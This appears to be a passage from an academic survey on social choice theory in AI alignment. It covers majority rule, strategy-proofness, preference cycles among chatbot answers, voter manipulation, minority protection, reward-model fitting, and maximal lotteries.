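3. Nobody may be a dictator.

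If the number of voters is odd, the uniqueness theorem for the Condorcet domain then leaves only majority rule. If the number is even, majority rule is the only one left among rules that treat all voters equally and all options equally.

The second premise is that the possible profiles are exactly those with a majority winner. Requiring only that every possible profile has a majority winner would allow a smaller domain, on which other rules may also be strategy-proof.

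No author seems to have made this argument in full, and its parts come from works with different aims. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, argue that training should favour majority winners because they best represent what a population wants. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, also want trained models to respect majorities, but they do not require strategy-proofness. Kleine Buening and colleagues require resistance to lying and propose using medians.

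Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) gives reasons for majority voting that don't depend on strategy-proofness. More people live under rules they endorsed, each person has one vote, and a public vote can make a decision legitimate.

The usual technical argument for combining people's preferences in an AI system leads to maximising a weighted sum of their utilities, rather than to majority rule. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace this argument to a 1955 theorem by John Harsanyi. The theorem shows, roughly, that a system must maximise such a sum if its choices satisfy the axioms of expected utility and respect unanimous preferences. The sum depends on how much people care, which majority rule ignores.

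### Whether open-ended answers have a majority winner

A chatbot can answer most requests in a practically unlimited number of ways. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens to majority winners as the number of answers grows. In its model, each annotator picks a favourite at random, with probability proportional to a fixed weight for each answer, then a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on.

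With at least three annotators and limits on how far the weights may differ, the probability of a majority cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. The second premise could still hold, because one answer may beat all the others while those others form a cycle. But Liu and colleagues also prove that the probability of a majority winner falls towards zero. With n answers and three annotators, it falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of answers roughly halves it. With many annotators, the rate is close to 1/n.

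These results assume a fixed number of annotators and a growing number of answers. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes the result on cycles as being about a growing pool of annotators, but in this model a larger pool usually has the opposite effect. Suppose one answer has weight 2 and every other answer has weight 1. A random annotator then prefers the first answer to any given rival with probability 2/3. The first answer beats that rival 74% of the time with three annotators and more than 99.9% of the time with 101. With 20 answers and 101 annotators, it is the majority winner at least 98% of the time.

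Adding annotators does not help avoid cycles if the weights are equal, as they may be for several wordings of the same answer. A cycle among three such wordings does little harm because nobody minds much which one wins, but cycles among answers that differ in substance are more worrying.

There is little evidence on how often such cycles occur. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on building a large set of comparisons, lists three common sources of inconsistency: near ties between answers that differ mainly in style, subjective tasks with several good answers, and groups of annotators who disagree. It does not give a rate of majority cycles. Liu and colleagues estimate a rate of about 6% for three answers, but they drew the shares of the six possible rankings at random.

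*Beyond Arrow* (2026) found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models. The options, however, were models, and the "voters" were measures such as accuracy, running time and output length. A subject counted as cyclic if any three of six measures produced a cycle among any three models. Even in a cyclic subject, some model may still have beaten all the others.

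None of these works measures how often people's comparisons of a chatbot's answers lack a majority winner. To measure this, researchers would need many people to compare the same answers to the same prompts, but developers usually pay for one judgement per pair.

### Short lists and numerical settings

A vote on a few principles suits the argument better. Suppose 10,001 people rank four principles for how a chatbot should discuss political questions. There are few options and many voters, as in the public elections that nearly always had a majority winner. If people could adopt several principles at once, the options would be combinations of principles, and majority preferences over these may form cycles even when each person's preferences are separable.

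The case for majority rule changes if the principles themselves are the voters. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) models training this way, and each principle, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, ranks the possible answers. A handful of voters with unrelated criteria resembles the city rankings in Boehmer and Schaar's data, most of which had no majority winner. Strategic misreporting is also not a concern when the voters are principles, so the first premise no longer matters.

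The public could also vote on a single number, such as how cautious a model should be on a scale from 0 to 100. If preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, there is always a majority winner. But the second premise still fails, this time because many profiles with a majority winner cannot arise. All of Moulin's generalised medians are strategy-proof when preferences are single-peaked, including rules that require broad support for a less cautious setting. The public may well prefer one of these rules for a dangerous capability.

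The argument therefore assumes an organiser who knows enough about voters to exclude every profile without a majority winner, but not enough to exclude any profile with one. In the exact theorem for odd electorates, failing to exclude even one close cycle can leave majority rule with no weight.

A defender of majority rule can reply that the exact theorems set too strict a standard, since a small group can't unseat a majority winner with a clear lead over every other option, however the rule handles cycles. This is a good practical defence, but it also supports other rules, because a single voter can't change a clear result under plurality voting or the Borda count either. The case for majority rule then depends on how much better it withstands manipulation by larger groups.

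### When misreporting is a threat

Majority rule can withstand false reports much better than the Borda count. Suppose 1,000 people take part in a public consultation on three principles. Of these, 550 rank them *a*, *b*, *c* and 450 rank them *b*, *a*, *c*. Under the Borda count, *a* wins by 1,550 points to 1,450. If 101 supporters of *b* report *b*, *c*, *a* instead, *a* falls to 1,449 points and *b* wins. Under majority rule, *a* wins even if all 450 do this, because 550 people still prefer *a* to each of the others.

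Such a campaign is plausible when people care about the result, know roughly how others will vote, and can coordinate. An open consultation on political or religious content meets all three conditions. Working out the lie may take some skill, but the organizers only have to do it once and can then tell their followers what to submit.

With sampled, paid annotators, the developer chooses who takes part, and the annotators usually have less chance to coordinate and less at stake. It is also unclear what would count as a false report. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out that annotators choose the answers that best meet given criteria, such as being "helpful", and ask how these judgements relate to what people actually prefer.

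For these annotators, unstable answers are probably a greater problem than strategic ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets in which people score answers to ordinary and safety-related questions. The typical annotator, not just a careless few, routinely gave inconsistent scores for similar prompts. A strategy-proof rule removes a reason to lie about a preference, but it does not help people form one. Spending money on clearer or repeated questions may do more good here than changing the voting rule.

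The theorems also assume a fixed list of voters, so choosing a strategy-proof rule does not protect an open consultation from fake accounts. In the example above, a beats b by 100 votes, so 101 fake accounts that rank b first would reverse the result under majority rule. Checking voters' identities is therefore at least as important as choosing the rule.

### Manipulation before anyone votes

Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, argues that research on voting has concentrated on one kind of manipulation and neglected the rest. He counts as manipulation any action that changes society's combined values in a way that suits whoever takes it. His examples, some of them deliberately extreme, fall under three decisions that every such system involves:

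| Decision | Manipulation by designers | Manipulation once the system is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a member of society | Count only allies | Kill rivals |
| How to measure people's values | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
| How to combine the values | Gerrymander | None listed |

A strategy-proof rule prevents none of these, because each can succeed when every ballot is honest. In the vote of 550 to 450, a campaign could reverse the result by changing the minds of 51 people in the majority. Baum does not think all such influence is wrong, and he wants more ethics teaching, which also changes people's values. Designers therefore need a separate standard for telling good influence from bad. They can't take it from the combined values, because the influence has already shaped those values.

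Mahendra Prasad calls a related difficulty the "democratic imposition problem". Whoever sets up a vote must impose some values, yet the procedure is supposed to be legitimate. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that a deliberative council with expert advisers could decide questions such as how much weight to give each group of stakeholders. That may be fairer than letting a company decide, but somebody still has to appoint the council and choose its voting rule.

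The condition that rules out a dictator applies only to voters, and a developer who writes the ballot can have more power than any of them. If majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, leaving c off the ballot makes a win, and leaving a off makes b win. A ballot can also omit the question of whether to build a system at all, which Bachmann and colleagues place before every other choice. People who may vote only on the personality of a companion chatbot for children cannot vote against building one.

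The choice of voters matters just as much. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that pooled labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors do not give society's preferences. Better aggregation of those labels would still leave out the preferences of people who were never asked. Conitzer and colleagues suggest using representative samples like those for citizens' assemblies, relying on elected representatives, or letting people pass their vote to someone they trust.

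### A vote of 51 to 49

Suppose 100 people decide whether a chatbot should ask before it describes violence in a story. For 51 of them, the question is a small nuisance, and not being asked is worth 1 to each. The other 49 find unexpected descriptions of violence distressing, and being asked is worth 10 to each. Each person gets 0 if the other side wins.

| Method | Result | Total value |
|---|---|---|
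| Majority rule | The chatbot doesn't ask | 51 |
| Add up honest values | The chatbot asks | 490 |
| Add up values when everyone claims 10 | The chatbot doesn't ask | 51 |
| Favourite of a randomly drawn person | The chatbot asks with probability 49% | 266 on average |
| Two-thirds majority needed to stop asking | The chatbot asks | 490 |
| Each user chooses for themselves | The chatbot asks those who want it | 541 |

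Majority rule gives up almost nine tenths of the value that the minority's option would provide. Asking people how strongly they feel does not solve this, because the 51 can claim 10 each and win by 510 points to 490. A two-thirds requirement is strategy-proof with two options, but it protects this minority only because they happen to prefer the status quo. With three or more options on the Condorcet domain, the uniqueness theorem excludes such a requirement.

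If people sometimes choose at random when they care little, ordinary labels contain some information about strength of preference. Halpern and colleagues describe a standard model in which values lie between 0 and 1, and a person prefers one answer to another with probability σ(η × the difference in value). A higher η means fewer random choices. Dividing the values in the example by 10 gives differences of 0.1 for the majority and 1 for the minority. If η is 20, members of the majority choose their own side only 88% of the time, while members of the minority almost always do. About 55% of labels then favour asking. But if the 51 label more carefully, their side wins again, although they have no more at stake.

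There may also be no common scale for comparing the strength of people's preferences, on which one person's 10 is ten times another person's 1. For this reason, Parand Alamdari and colleagues, in *Policy Aggregation* (2024), strongly prefer methods whose result stays the same when someone's values are rescaled, and they turn to voting rules based on rankings. This objection counts against adding up self-reported scores, but it is less convincing when outside evidence, such as medical evidence, shows that one group has much more to lose. A developer could then protect that group with a fixed limit on what the vote may decide.

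Letting each user choose gives the highest total in the example, and nobody has a reason to lie about a setting that affects only themselves. This approach doesn't work for requests that affect other people, such as help with a cyberattack. Even personal settings can cause conflict if people care about what others' chatbots say. Abhilash Mishra's *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies a theorem by Amartya Sen to this problem. Sen proved that if people may have any preferences, no rule can give two people the final say over even one choice each and also respect every unanimous preference. Halpern and colleagues add that personalised models may narrow what users read and reinforce their existing views.

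The harm to a minority grows if the same people lose repeatedly. In Feffer and colleagues' model of averaged priorities, a majority can win every dispute. A majority vote on each question has the same effect when the same 51 people always agree.

### Fitting rewards to majorities

A developer who accepts majority rule in principle still has to build it into a model. Ge and colleagues set two conditions for doing so. *Pareto optimality* requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher reward. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if the majority's preferences between pairs of answers form a ranking that the reward model can express, its rewards follow that ranking. They assume that each answer has fixed features, and that both people's values and the model's rewards are weighted sums of these features.

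Under these assumptions, they prove that the usual ways of fitting rewards to comparisons, including the Bradley–Terry method, can violate both conditions. The Pareto failure is surprising because the Borda count always satisfies Pareto optimality, and Bradley–Terry rewards put answers in the same order as the Borda count when every answer can have any reward. Hollender and Kraiczy show the cause with a one-annotator example.

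The annotator values an answer at half its first feature plus its second. The answers a, b and c have the features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01), so they are worth 0.5, 0 and 0.005, and the annotator prefers c to b. Suppose the squares of the model's two weights must add up to 1. The comparisons of a with b and c involve large differences in the first feature, so the best fit puts almost all the weight on that feature. The differences between b and c are tiny, so comparing them hardly affects the fit. The fitted reward of c is then about −0.01, below b's reward of 0, even though the only annotator prefers c.

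In practice, disagreement between annotators can limit the weights in a similar way, because training penalises large weights whenever some people disagree with the model. Hollender and Kraiczy show that Pareto optimality can still fail with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks. They also show that it holds for weighted sums under idealised conditions, where the comparisons cover all directions evenly and all involve equally large differences. Even then, the rewards can contradict a majority ranking.

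If rewards are fitted to majority labels instead, they follow the majority ranking whenever the model can express it. But Ge and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, any rule that uses only the direction of each majority violates Pareto optimality. Such a rule treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one, so when the model's features don't allow it to satisfy every majority, it may override a preference that everyone shares. Their own method, Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, meets both conditions. It considers only rankings that respect unanimous preferences, and among these it favours answers with many majority wins.

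None of this makes the result strategy-proof. The uniqueness theorem covers rules that pick a single winner, but a reward model ranks all the answers. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) proves that, with four or more alternatives and enough voters, no rule that accepts every profile and returns a ranking can be strategy-proof and also return the majority ranking whenever there is one.

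### Rival rules on the same ballots

Conitzer and colleagues propose a research programme on what the options are, who gives feedback, in what form, and how to combine it, but they do not recommend one rule. They illustrate the last question with 23 voters, of whom 4 rank a b c, 4 rank a c b, 9 rank b c a, 4 rank c a b and 2 rank c b a. Majorities prefer a to b by one vote, b to c by three and c to a by seven.

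| Rule | Winner |
|---|---|
| Majority rule | None |
| Borda count | c |
| Instant run-off (ranked-choice voting) | a |
| Ranked pairs, which here ignores the narrowest majority | b |
| Maximal lottery | a with probability 27%, b with 64%, c with 9% |

The uniqueness theorem doesn't apply here because the profile lies outside its domain. Each of the other rules elects the majority winner at some profiles, and ranked pairs and maximal lotteries do so whenever there is one. The choice between those two depends on what should happen when there is no majority winner, as in this profile.

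A *maximal lottery* gives each option a chance of winning so that no other lottery beats it. If we draw one option from the maximal lottery and one from any other lottery, then ask a random person which they prefer, the maximal lottery's option wins at least as often as it loses. In a cycle of three, each option's chance is proportional to the majority margin between the other two, so in the example a, b and c get chances of 3/11, 7/11 and 1/11. Option b gets the highest chance because it loses only to a, by one vote.

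Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries for training language models. They prove that these lotteries are approximated by an existing method, *Nash learning from human feedback*, which trains a model so that people prefer its answers to any other model's at least half the time. Language models already draw their answers at random, so a lottery is easier to use here than in an election. Conitzer and colleagues write that varying the answer to a controversial question may also be fairer than always leaving out the same considerations.

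Maximal lotteries also do relatively well on welfare. Halpern and colleagues report that in the model with random choices, when η is large and each person makes one comparison, every method can lose a factor of about η/2 in the worst case. Maximal lotteries do no worse than this, while ordinary RLHF can lose a factor of at least about η. Adding exact copies of an answer doesn't change the result of maximal lotteries, although adding near-copies can.

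Maximal lotteries are less impressive on the two problems that matter most here, protecting minorities and preventing manipulation. In the vote of 51 to 49, a maximal lottery always picks the majority's option, so it protects minorities only when there is no majority winner. Voters can also manipulate it. When all three margins in a cycle are equal, each option gets the same chance, so a voter who cares little for their second choice can gain by creating such a cycle. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, some of the links between maximal lotteries and training still rest on preprints and are not settled practice.

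Random dictatorship is strategy-proof on all profiles, and it technically satisfies the premise that nobody dictates, since each voter has only a chance of deciding. If a model randomly draws a new voter for each request, a group with 1% of the voters decides about one request in a hundred. That may be a good way to vary the style of a poem, but it would be a terrible way to decide whether to explain how to make a weapon.

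Prasad's 2018 framework for value alignment uses approval voting, in which people mark every option they find acceptable and the option with the most marks wins. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* places his work among democratic approaches, which choose principles through voting and discussion instead of continuously adding up people's views.

Approval voting fits the theory well if people see each option as either acceptable or not and have no further preferences. Nobody then gains by lying, because approving an unacceptable option can only help it and leaving out an acceptable one can only hurt it. Voters who approve both or neither of two options don't care which wins, so the option with more approvals is also the one more voters prefer, and majority cycles are impossible. Criteria for releasing a model may suit this assumption, since each reviewer can say whether a criterion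 is good enough.

If people have full rankings, however, they must decide how many options to approve, and they can influence the result through that choice. When the 23 voters above approve only their favourite, b wins with 9 votes. When they all approve their top two, c wins with 19. Both sets of ballots are honest in the sense that nobody approves an option while leaving out one they like better.

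Prasad also approaches dishonest voting differently from the theorems. Drawing on Condorcet's political writings, he looks for institutions that would make as many voters as possible honest, altruistic, well informed and independent-minded.
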